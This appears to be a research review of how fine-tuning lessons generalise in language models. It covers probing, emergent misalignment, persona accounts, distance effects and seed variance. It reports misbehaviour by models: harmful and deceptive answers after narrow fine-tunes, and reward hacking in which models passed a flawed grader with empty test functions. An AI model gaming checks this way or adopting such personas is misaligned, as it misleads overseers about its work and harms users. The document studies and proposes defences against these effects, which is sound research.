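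Results varied widely between surface features, which the averages don't show. Most models ignored sentence length and followed grammar, even without contrast examples. They tended strongly to follow capitalisation, and less strongly to follow word order or the presence of "the". RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually followed grammar over "the" when both fitted the labels perfectly. The rule that surface features are easy to learn is therefore too crude to predict what a fine-tune will learn from wording and format.

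The experiment is good evidence that more pretraining changes which feature a model learns, since the researchers controlled the pretraining of 12 of the models. The evidence for what happens beyond a billion words is weaker, because it comes from a single model, RoBERTa-base. That model was also trained on news and web pages that the others were not, and the researchers used smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text. Either difference could partly explain the preference for grammar.

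### Being able to use a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model to represent features fairly early and to favour the useful ones much later. This seems to conflict with the claim that extractability predicts use, because the model could already extract the grammatical features after 100 million words but needed billions more before it relied on them.

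This may be partly because the controls were pass-or-fail. A model could pass a control even if the grammatical feature was much harder for it to learn than "contains 'the'", and Lovering and colleagues' results depend on the relative difficulty of the two. Further pretraining could keep making the grammatical feature easier relative to the other after accuracy had stopped rising.

Other measurements make this less convincing. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) measured description lengths in RoBERTa models with increasing amounts of pretraining, and most of the fall came before 100 million words. If the grammatical features in the ambiguous tasks followed the same course, they were nearly as extractable as they would ever be long before the models began to prefer them. The two sets of results cover different features, though, so they don't strictly conflict.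 Testing this would require computing the ratios for Warstadt and colleagues' own pairs of features at each stage of pretraining.

A model can also come to rely less on a feature even as the feature becomes easier to extract. Some training methods discourage a model from using known shortcuts, such as word overlap or the presence of a negation. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured description lengths after such training and found that the shortcuts had become easier to extract. Someone looking only at the probe results would have predicted that the model relied on them more.

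This matters for chat models, which have gone through extensive post-training before any developer fine-tunes them. Post-training may discourage a model from favouring one nationality over another while leaving nationality very easy to extract, in which case a probe would rank "British" too high. No experiment described here has tested this on a chat model, and results on BERT and RoBERTa would not reveal this kind of error.

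Researchers also disagree more generally about what probes measure. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, note that the usual definition, the amount of linguistic information in a representation, has led to paradoxical results. They argue that a probe should measure how far a representation predisposes a learner toward solving a particular task, which is close to what a developer wants to know before fine-tuning. On this measure, fastText, an older and much simpler word representation, did better than BERT on some tasks, so a more capable model does not always make the relevant feature easier to learn.

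### Ambiguous examples in the prompt

Language models can also learn a rule from examples in the prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) applied the ambiguous design to prompts, using examples that fit more than one feature. The model's weights don't change in this setting, so any preference between the features must come from earlier training. That preference may or may not predict which feature the model would learn from fine-tuning.

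*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tests more recent models on a task that psychologists designed for people. The learner sees objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out which of them an invented word such as "wudsy" describes. The rule may be "blue", or "blue or small, but not both", or it may depend on the other objects, as in "the only medium-sized one". The learner gets feedback after each set of objects, which gradually rules out the alternatives. Researchers infer the learner's preferences from the order in which it learns the rules and from its mistakes.

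The leading account of how people infer rules is a family of statistical models. These models have built-in logical operators, such as "and", "or" and "not", and search for combinations that fit the examples. Loo and colleagues found that language models, which have no built-in logical operators, match human behaviour at least as well. The two kinds of model also predict that learners will infer different rules. A developer who ranked candidate rules by how many logical operators they contain would therefore be using the wrong kind of model.

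Results on coloured shapes probably understate how easily a language model learns a combination like "Victorian scientist". The shapes task has three attributes and yes/no answers, much like the example of the four scientists. But an object's size has nothing to do with its colour, whereas "Victorian scientist" is a category that appears many times in a language model's pretraining data.

### Changing what the model has read

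If pretraining determines which features are easy to learn, changing its content should change later behaviour even when the amount of pretraining stays the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. This supports the general idea, but the experiment did not test how pretraining affects which feature a model learns when two fit the same examples.

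A pair of models released in April 2026 would allow a more direct test, using era as the attribute. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, and a "modern twin" trained on web text with the same architecture and amount of computation. Fine-tuning both on Audubon's outdated bird names would show how the same examples affect models pretrained on different text. The names signal a distant period relative to the modern twin's training text, but many would be less unusual relative to Talkie's. Talkie also already writes like someone from the past, so a test for a nineteenth-century persona would need a baseline measured before fine-tuning.

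The comparison would be complicated because Talkie does worse than its twin on standard tests, even after its makers allow for questions about events after 1930, and because the filter missed some later text. The conflict test for the four scientists would also need to change. Stephen Hawking was born in 1942, so Talkie's training text should contain nothing about him. Paul Dirac, who was already publishing in the 1920s, would be a better choice.

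### Could a probe rank the features of the four scientists?

In Lovering and colleagues' work, the features are properties of the input, and the label is the output. In the favourite-people data, the prompts are all much the same question, and the features (nationality, era and profession) are properties of the answer. An ordinary probe that predicts "British" from the name Faraday would measure how easily the model recognises British people, which may differ from how easily it learns to name them.

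A forecast based on Marty and colleagues' method would fine-tune copies of the model on a separate dataset for each attribute, which comes closer to the right measurement. But most of the bits needed to predict a name would have nothing to do with the rule, because a model that has fully learned "British" still can't predict which British person comes next. The developer would have to subtract those bits and compare only what remains for each attribute.

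The wording of the answers might be the most extractable feature, but learning it doesn't displace the others. Suppose every training answer begins "I have always admired", followed by a name. Learning the phrase doesn't reduce the model's errors on the name, so training still pushes the model to learn something about the names. Nationality, era and profession do compete with each other, because each can account for the same names.

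The measurements would probably be too imprecise to clearly rank a famous scientist's nationality, century and profession, which are all basic facts found in the first line of an encyclopedia entry. In the reinforcement learning study, repeating the same probe on GPT-2 with different random seeds gave standard deviations between about 1% and 18% of the mean. That was precise enough for the study because the ratios between features ranged from 0.19 to 5.64. But if the description lengths of the scientist's three features differed by only 10%, a few runs could easily put them in the wrong order. A probe is better suited to finding a large mismatch, such as when a developer hopes to teach a subtle feature with data that also fit an obvious one.

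A ranking also covers only the features someone thought to include. "Answer as a Victorian would" isn't an attribute of Faraday, so a developer who listed the four men's attributes would not measure it. The same goes for "state a preference when asked for one", Terry's best guess about what his sports models learned.

Finally, a probe run before fine-tuning doesn't account for the contrast examples that changed the outcome in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. The pretrained model is the same with or without those examples, so the probe measures the same description lengths.

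## When a narrow lesson spreads and when it stays in its context

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. In the training answers, the assistant wrote code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers had discovered emergent misalignment, which Rao and colleagues later studied with risky financial advice.

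*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One replaced the insecure code with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant would also write insecure code for a teacher, so the examples no longer imply bad intentions.

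The teaching material had seemed harmless, but it could also cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on it and placed the usual test questions inside a message that resembled the training requests, beginning "I'm preparing materials for my class". The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never did so when the questions had their ordinary wording. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o trained on the teaching material gave them only 0.3% of the time, even with the classroom wording.

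### The model as a mixture of personas

One explanation treats a language model as a mixture of personas. The probability that it gives answer y to prompt x is then

P(y | x) = Σₚ P(y | x, p) P(p | x)

The sum runs over personas p, such as a competent assistant or a malicious one. P(p | x) is the weight of persona p for prompt x, and P(y | x, p) is the probability that this persona would give answer y.

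Suppose the malicious persona starts with a probability of 0.1% and the competent one with 99.9%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the malicious persona writes insecure code half the time and the competent one 1% of the time. An insecure answer is therefore 50 times as likely from the malicious persona. By Bayes' rule, one such answer raises the malicious persona's probability from 0.1% to 4.8%, a second to 71% and a third to 99%. If the user asks for insecure code to show a class, both personas write it about equally often, so the probabilities do not change, however many examples there are.

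Fine-tuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule directly, but its gradient points the same way. If the model stores each persona's weight as a score sₚ, with higher scores giving larger weights, then

∂ log P(y | x) / ∂sₚ = P(p | x, y) − P(p | x)

The right-hand side is the persona's probability after seeing the answer minus its probability before. For the first insecure answer, the difference is 0.048 − 0.001 = 0.047, so training raises the malicious persona's score. When a teacher requested the code, the difference is zero.

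If all prompts share the same persona scores, raising the malicious persona's score on coding requests also changes the answers to questions about dinner parties. The formula doesn't require shared scores, however. Training could raise the malicious persona's weight only for coding prompts, or it could change P(y | x, p) so that the competent persona starts writing insecure code. Each of these changes fits the training data. The formula can describe both a broad lesson and a narrow one, but further evidence is needed to show which one a model learns.

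Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a version of this account in words in *The Persona Selection Model*. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many real people and fictional characters because it has to predict text by and about them. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Someone who puts security holes into code unasked is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant. Someone who uses outdated bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, which would explain why a model trained on such names also stated that the United States has 38 states.

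The teaching-material result has been compared to raising a child. Praising a child for bullying teaches the child to bully, but praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches acting. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts.

A developer can answer this question about characters before training, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. This seems to have happened in Terry's experiment, where the Southern and coastal models did not come to differ in politics as typical fans of those teams would. The data may instead have suggested "a person who states preferences", but Terry arrived at that description only after seeing the results.

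Marks and colleagues also discuss answers that no ordinary character would give. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a habit of rejecting correct sums, rejected one after agreeing with it in its private reasoning. They suggest the model was trying to combine conflicting beliefs about the Assistant and did it badly. That may be right, but if a failed simulation can explain any strange answer, strange answers can't be evidence against the theory. They say they are unsure how complete an account the theory gives.

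### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice was asked for ways to make money quickly and listed robbing a bank first.

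The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features of GPT-4o's internal activity. They measured which features became more active on 44 test prompts after the harmful fine-tunes and kept the top 1,000. To see which of these caused harmful answers, they added each one to the original model's activity, an intervention called steering. Ten features controlled harmful answers most strongly.

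They named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers. The change in this feature alone also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues chose the features because they could cause misalignment, so steering with them was likely to work. The more informative findings are that the same features worked in models trained on different subjects and that they came from pretraining text instead of the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 when the researchers ranked features only by their activity on the training prompts, without using the misalignment test.

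Absurdly bad advice could come from a villain or from someone joking, so it fits more than one persona. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and they gave more satirical answers. Subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. These sarcasm features suggest that "the model became evil" is too simple a description. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour.

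Reinforcement learning produced the same broad effect in OpenAI's o3-mini when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers. The misaligned versions sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In Marty and colleagues' terms, broad misalignment would have a short description in the model's own features.

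The change was also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code brought its rate of misaligned answers close to zero, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. After further training, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. The health advice seems to have undone the spread of the lesson more than the lesson itself. Rao and colleagues' experience with answer length is a reason for some caution about such quick recoveries.

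In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared training on bad character with training on bad information. They instructed a model to be evil, had it answer questions about health, careers and cars, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. This made both models much more misaligned than training on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice, which caused almost no misalignment. The incorrect advice also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while the evil answers barely changed them.

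The mixture formula would predict this, because openly malicious answers distinguish a malicious persona from an ignorant one better than wrong answers do. But those answers also demonstrate malice directly, so less of the resulting behaviour is emergent. Incorrect advice also had almost no effect here, whereas it had a strong effect on GPT-4o.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

If broad and narrow lessons both fit the data, something must make training favor the broad one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* by forcing a model to learn the narrow one. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model answered medical questions badly about 60% of the time and gave misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time.

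Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't confine the harm to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With a smaller share, it learned neither bad medical advice nor broad misalignment well.

The researchers kept the lesson within medicine by penalising changes to the model's answers in other fields during training. They measured these changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here shows how far the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities had moved from the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

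They then compared the broad and narrow solutions, using LoRA adapters of two sizes and a single steering vector. The broad solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller change to the model. It was also less affected when they added random noise to the trained parameters. When they removed the penalty and kept training the narrow models on the same medical data, the models returned to the broad solution.

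A generally harmful model predicts bad medical advice better than a model that specialises in it, which is odd. One plausible but untested explanation, suggested in the discussion of the post, is that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and can never do so with complete certainty. Suppose the broad model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90 on every question. If the narrow model does so only for medical questions, and it assigns a 95% probability to a question being medical, the bad answer gets 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The loss on that example rises from 0.105 to 0.157. The difference is small, but it favours the broad model on every training example.

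A reader of the post pointed out a weakness in the comparison of losses. The narrow models were also trained to satisfy the penalty, so we would expect them to fit the medical data somewhat less well. Their return to the broad solution after the penalty was removed is better evidence, because both kinds of model then had the same objective.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found no strong runs in which the model fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with a real preference for the broad solution, although other changes to training might still find a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues got narrow models without a penalty by training the smallest adapter repeatedly on about four different examples. With five, the broad effect sometimes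 appeared. But these narrow models gave bad medical advice much less often, so repetition worked less well than the penalty.

None of this explains why the model has a compact representation of harmfulness that covers medicine, politics and crime together. Pretraining may be the reason. In stories and in life, people who do one terrible thing often do others, so linking different kinds of harm would help a model predict text.

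### Effects that weaken with distance

"Broadly misaligned" can give the impression that a model behaves badly everywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the harm depends on how close a prompt is to the training data. They measured closeness in the original model, before the harmful fine-tune, by

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

Here h(x) is the model's internal activity in a middle layer at the last token of prompt x, and μ is the average of h(x) over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when h(x) and μ point in the same direction, so d is small for prompts that the model represents much like the training prompts.

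The test used 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, chosen because each could receive a harmful answer. After fine-tuning, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was. The researchers sorted the questions by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and averaged the ratings in each bin. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the mean rank correlation between distance and rating was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

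These correlations probably overstate how well distance would predict the answer to a single question. Averaging within bins removes much of the noise, and the researchers report the layer that worked best in each case, though many other layers showed the same trend. The ratings are also imperfect, as the language model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with those of human annotators.

Distance from the training data can overlap with how much room a prompt leaves for a harmful answer. Requests for advice or opinions leave more room than requests for a translation, and in the datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, they were also closer to the training data. This makes the two explanations hard to separate. The insecure-code dataset didn't have this overlap and still showed the trend.

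In Google's Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, the correlation changed sign when the researchers used straight-line distance instead of the cosine, because straight-line distance mostly reflected how large the activity was. Distance also failed to predict the effect of rewording a question or adding random tokens to the end. Adding tokens could change the average rating of the same question by more than 50 points, but the rank correlations with distance were close to zero. Distance seems to capture differences in topic between prompts but miss the effects of small changes in form.

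The format of the training data affected how much misalignment resulted. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and insecure code as programming advice. The advice format produced more misalignment, and changing the format lowered the rate by 52.5% on average. The test questions were also conversational, so this result is consistent with a lesson spreading mainly to similar prompts.

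Other work supports the general pattern. Zhang and colleagues report that a model's activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Effects other than misalignment can also fade with distance from the training topics. In *Understanding LLM Generalization through Fine-Tuning*, models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted politically, and the shift was weaker on questions further from those topics, although it still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias.

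### Whether the persona and distance accounts conflict

Li and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of the persona explanation. The results conflict with a simple version of it, in which fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil character, but they are consistent with the mixture formula, because the weight P(p | x) depends on the prompt. Training may raise the malicious persona's weight a lot for prompts close to the examples and only slightly for distant ones, which would produce the observed correlation.

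The main argument against personas is based on a comparison with prompting. Li and colleagues used a system prompt to tell four original models to be evil, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on insecure code. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones. But the correlation for the prompted models was −0.66 in one and +0.69 in another, so the average near zero isn't evidence that distance was irrelevant in each. The comparison does show that fine-tuning on insecure code has different effects from an evil system prompt, but it doesn't rule out a role for personas.

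A stronger objection to the idea that one misaligned persona lies behind every case comes from the open model Olmo 3.1. The direction of internal change that separated harmful from harmless answers was similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77. Between medical advice and insecure code the cosine was −0.04, so those two directions had almost nothing in common. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. These results fit several personas better than one. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code gave the most distinctive pattern of features.

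*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives another reason to distinguish kinds of persona. It uses probes trained to tell true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, took on the identity in 98% of tests, but false claims that those figures believed moved up the scale by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved up by 0.28.

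The two sets of claims are about different subjects, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if "persona" describes both cases, it can mean either a model that plays a part or one whose internal sorting of true and false has changed. A developer who knew only that a dataset suggests a persona couldn't tell which to expect.

A useful experiment would measure the toxic persona feature's activity on prompts at different distances from the training data. If its activity fell along with the harm, the distance and persona explanations would describe the same change. If the feature stayed equally active while the answers became harmless, the persona explanation could not account for the decline on its own.

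### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

Details of the prompt, as well as the distance between topics, limit how far a lesson spreads. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. A fifth were fish recipes that contained poison, and the rest were harmless and had no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions, but when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had acted as contrast examples that tied the harm to fish.

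A developer who trains a behaviour under a particular system prompt may hope that it stays confined to that prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the behaviour spread. ChatGPT offered several personalities, including a "Nerdy" one whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful and wise mentor. The reward OpenAI used to train this personality turned out to favour metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

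Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses, so the habit looks closely tied to the Nerdy prompt.

Over training, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The gap between the rates widens by about nine percentage points, which suggests a narrow lesson, but both rates grow tenfold, which suggests a broad one. Claims about how far a behaviour spreads can therefore depend on whether a researcher reports the percentage-point gap or the proportional growth.

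OpenAI thinks later training made the spread worse. Once the model used creature words more often, they appeared in the answers it generated for new training data, and the next round of fine-tuning trained the model on them again. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned these creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

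### Distance from the default persona

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used goblins in a controlled study of when a behaviour stays with the prompt it was trained under. It proposes that a model's default persona, the helpful assistant that appears without a system prompt, also influences its answers under every other prompt. A behaviour should therefore spread when training changes the default persona. If the training prompt calls up a very different persona, training should mostly change that persona, and the behaviour should stay with that prompt.

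Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B without a system prompt made it accept every harmful request in a test. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered its acceptance rate to 26.2%, while the original model refused them all.

The main experiment fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answers, and reward hacking (here, writing code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem). The training data for each behaviour came in 15 versions, which differed only in the system prompt used in every example, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or an instruction to play an angel, a merchant or a cyborg. Training each model separately on each version gave 120 fine-tuned models.

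For each model, the researchers calculated narrowness, which for most behaviours is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% elsewhere, its narrowness is 50 points. They also measured how far each prompt's persona was from the default before fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through the original model under each prompt and averaged its middle-layer activity at the last input token. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between that average and the average with no system prompt.

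Training prompts farther from the default produced narrower lessons. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.47. Zhao and colleagues caution that the strength of the correlation varied between behaviours, and that distance can be used to rank training prompts by expected spread but not to predict how much a lesson will spread.

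A separate experiment with risky financial advice fits the same idea. Llama-3.1-8B learned to give the advice under a system prompt intended as a trigger, and the researchers then asked it general questions. When the trigger was a session number, 57.1% of answers given under the trigger were misaligned, compared with 48.8% under other prompts. When the trigger described the model as a homunculus, a creature made by alchemists, the figures were 67.0% and 27.7%. A session number suggests no particular character, so it gave the model little basis for a separate persona.

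### Where the lesson sits, and how earlier training moves it

Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find where the behaviours were stored. They ran the fine-tuned model on a prompt and replaced its activations at one layer with the original model's activations on the same input. They did this either for the tokens of the system prompt or for those of the short header that opens every assistant answer. If the behaviour then became rarer, the replaced activations had helped to produce it.

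Patching the system prompt removed more of the behaviour in models with narrow lessons, while patching the shared header removed more in models with broad ones. For example, patching the header at layer 16 of a model that had learned reward hacking as a "helpful assistant" lowered the rate from 72% to 46%. The header is the same in every conversation, so a change there would naturally carry over to other prompts. But much of the behaviour survived, so no single layer held all of it.

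The correlation between distance and narrowness could have come from other differences between the prompts, so the researchers tried to change the distance. In one experiment, they trained a model without a system prompt and then trained it again with one. The table gives the results when both stages taught the same behaviour, averaged over three second-stage prompts.

| Behaviour | Where measured | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
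|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | second-stage prompt | 40.2% | 63.8% | 72.8% |
| Goblins | other prompts | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Reward hacking | second-stage prompt | 74.2% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Reward hacking | other prompts | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Much of the spread after both stages was left over from the first. But the second stage raised goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%, although it had produced almost none there when used alone, so the earlier training had made the later lesson spread. The effect also occurred between different behaviours, but was weaker. Training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of agreeing with wrong answers from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

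In a second experiment, the researchers taught the model none of the target behaviours in advance. Instead, they used 8,000 ordinary web texts to train it, under one system prompt, to reproduce what it would write without a system prompt. For a prompt based on OpenAI's Nerdy personality, the distance from the default fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Reward hacking learned afterwards under that prompt spread completely, with its narrowness falling from 18.5 points to −0.1.

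This is good evidence that closeness to the default causes a lesson to spread, but closeness isn't the whole explanation. Goblin mentions stayed mostly with the Nerdy-style prompt even after the same treatment, though their narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points. In a control with two unrelated personas, which barely changed the distance, narrowness for agreeing with wrong answers still fell from 26.0 to 16.9, so some of the effect must come from the extra training itself.

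The goblin result also differs from OpenAI's, where the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on much larger models and then reused their output in later fine-tuning. If that output appeared without the Nerdy prompt, the later fine-tuning would have trained the habit directly into the default persona.

### Holding the default persona in place

If lessons spread through the default persona, keeping it fixed should confine them. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularization. It trains the model under the chosen system prompt and adds a penalty for any change in its answers without one:

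loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) with no system prompt

This penalty covers another prompt, whereas a similar one that Soligo and colleagues had used to keep bad advice within medicine covered other subjects. The researchers applied it to reward hacking learned under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt that normally lets behaviour spread widely. Without the penalty, Qwen3-4B hacked in 69.0% of cases under that prompt and 69.5% under others; with it, the rates were 74.2% and 10.7%. The penalty worked less well in Llama-3.1-8B, where hacking under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%. It also reduced the spread under many prompts it did not cover, as one would expect if the prompts share a default persona.

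The largest effect came in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error, so an empty test received the same reward as a correct program. For this experiment, the researchers reversed the direction of the KL penalty, so that it mainly discouraged answers the original model would rarely have given, and multiplied it by 0.05. The table shows reward hacking across four test prompts and average accuracy on the same prompts.

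| Training | Reward hacking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 44.0% |
| With a standard KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| With the persona-preserving penalty | at most 0.2% | 44.2% |

After ordinary training, the model exploited the grader in 53.6% of cases even under a prompt that told it not to. Both penalties stopped this. With the persona-preserving penalty, the model also kept the accuracy it had gained, scoring about four points higher than with the standard penalty. Accuracy varied by several points between repeated runs, so the size of this advantage is less certain than the drop in grader exploitation.

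In the supervised experiments, the penalty confined the behaviour to the training prompt, but in reinforcement learning it removed the hacking under that prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that supervised examples show the model the behaviour directly, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward an exploit that the model tries. If the penalty makes attempts rarer under every prompt, the model may never discover the exploit.

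In all of these experiments, the context is a fixed system prompt. In real conversations, it may also come from earlier messages, a document or the way a user frames a question. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance from the default persona matters in the same way in those cases. The fishing-trip questions show that a few words from the user can bring out a lesson that a standard test misses.

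## How much depends on chance

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model on the same four scientists twenty times, and 14 copies learn "British" while six learn "scientist". Someone who knew only the model and the data could forecast these proportions, but they could correctly predict the rule a single copy learned at most 70% of the time, however well they understood availability, simplicity and personas.

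Runs differ because training involves random choices, which a program generates from a starting number called the seed. The seed usually sets the order of the training examples and the initial values of any new weights. In LoRA, the thin matrix B normally starts at zero and A at random values, so every run begins with a model that behaves exactly like the original, but the runs can diverge as training proceeds.

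### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out sentences from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

The conflict test included sentence pairs that share their words even though the first sentence does not imply the second, like the earlier example of the lawyer and the judge. Guessing would score 50%.

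| How the pair is built | Lowest score | Mean | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager...") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Chance made a large difference in four of these constructions and almost none in passive sentences, which nearly every copy got wrong. The copies were more consistently wrong on the two other shortcuts tested, scoring 1–14% and 3–24%. A fine-tune can therefore be predictable in some respects but not others.

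D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. Using a different seed left ordinary accuracy intact but changed the results of stress tests.

### Brackets and questions

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained many small transformers from scratch on two tasks with known candidate rules. In one, the model labels a string of brackets true or false. A counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one, so it rejects "())(". Every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

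All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. The conflict test used 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but faulty nesting. When the researchers mapped the models by their answers, they saw three groups. On the conflict test, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 used an unexpected rule that accepts any string starting with an opening bracket. The remaining 158 models met none of these definitions, so the groups are less distinct than they appear on the map.

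The unexpected rule doesn't fit the training data, since it gets half of the false strings wrong, so the 18 models must have used something else on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned the first-symbol rule early in training and later suppressed it only on strings like those in the data. A developer who lists only the rules that fit the data could miss a rule like this.

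Much of the variety came from the settings rather than chance. All the models that used the first symbol had one layer and were trained without weight decay, the practice of shrinking weights during training. With it, one-layer models always learned to count. But even among models with the same settings, changing the initial weights or the order of the data could move the conflict-test score by more than 90 percentage points. These two sources of randomness mattered about equally.

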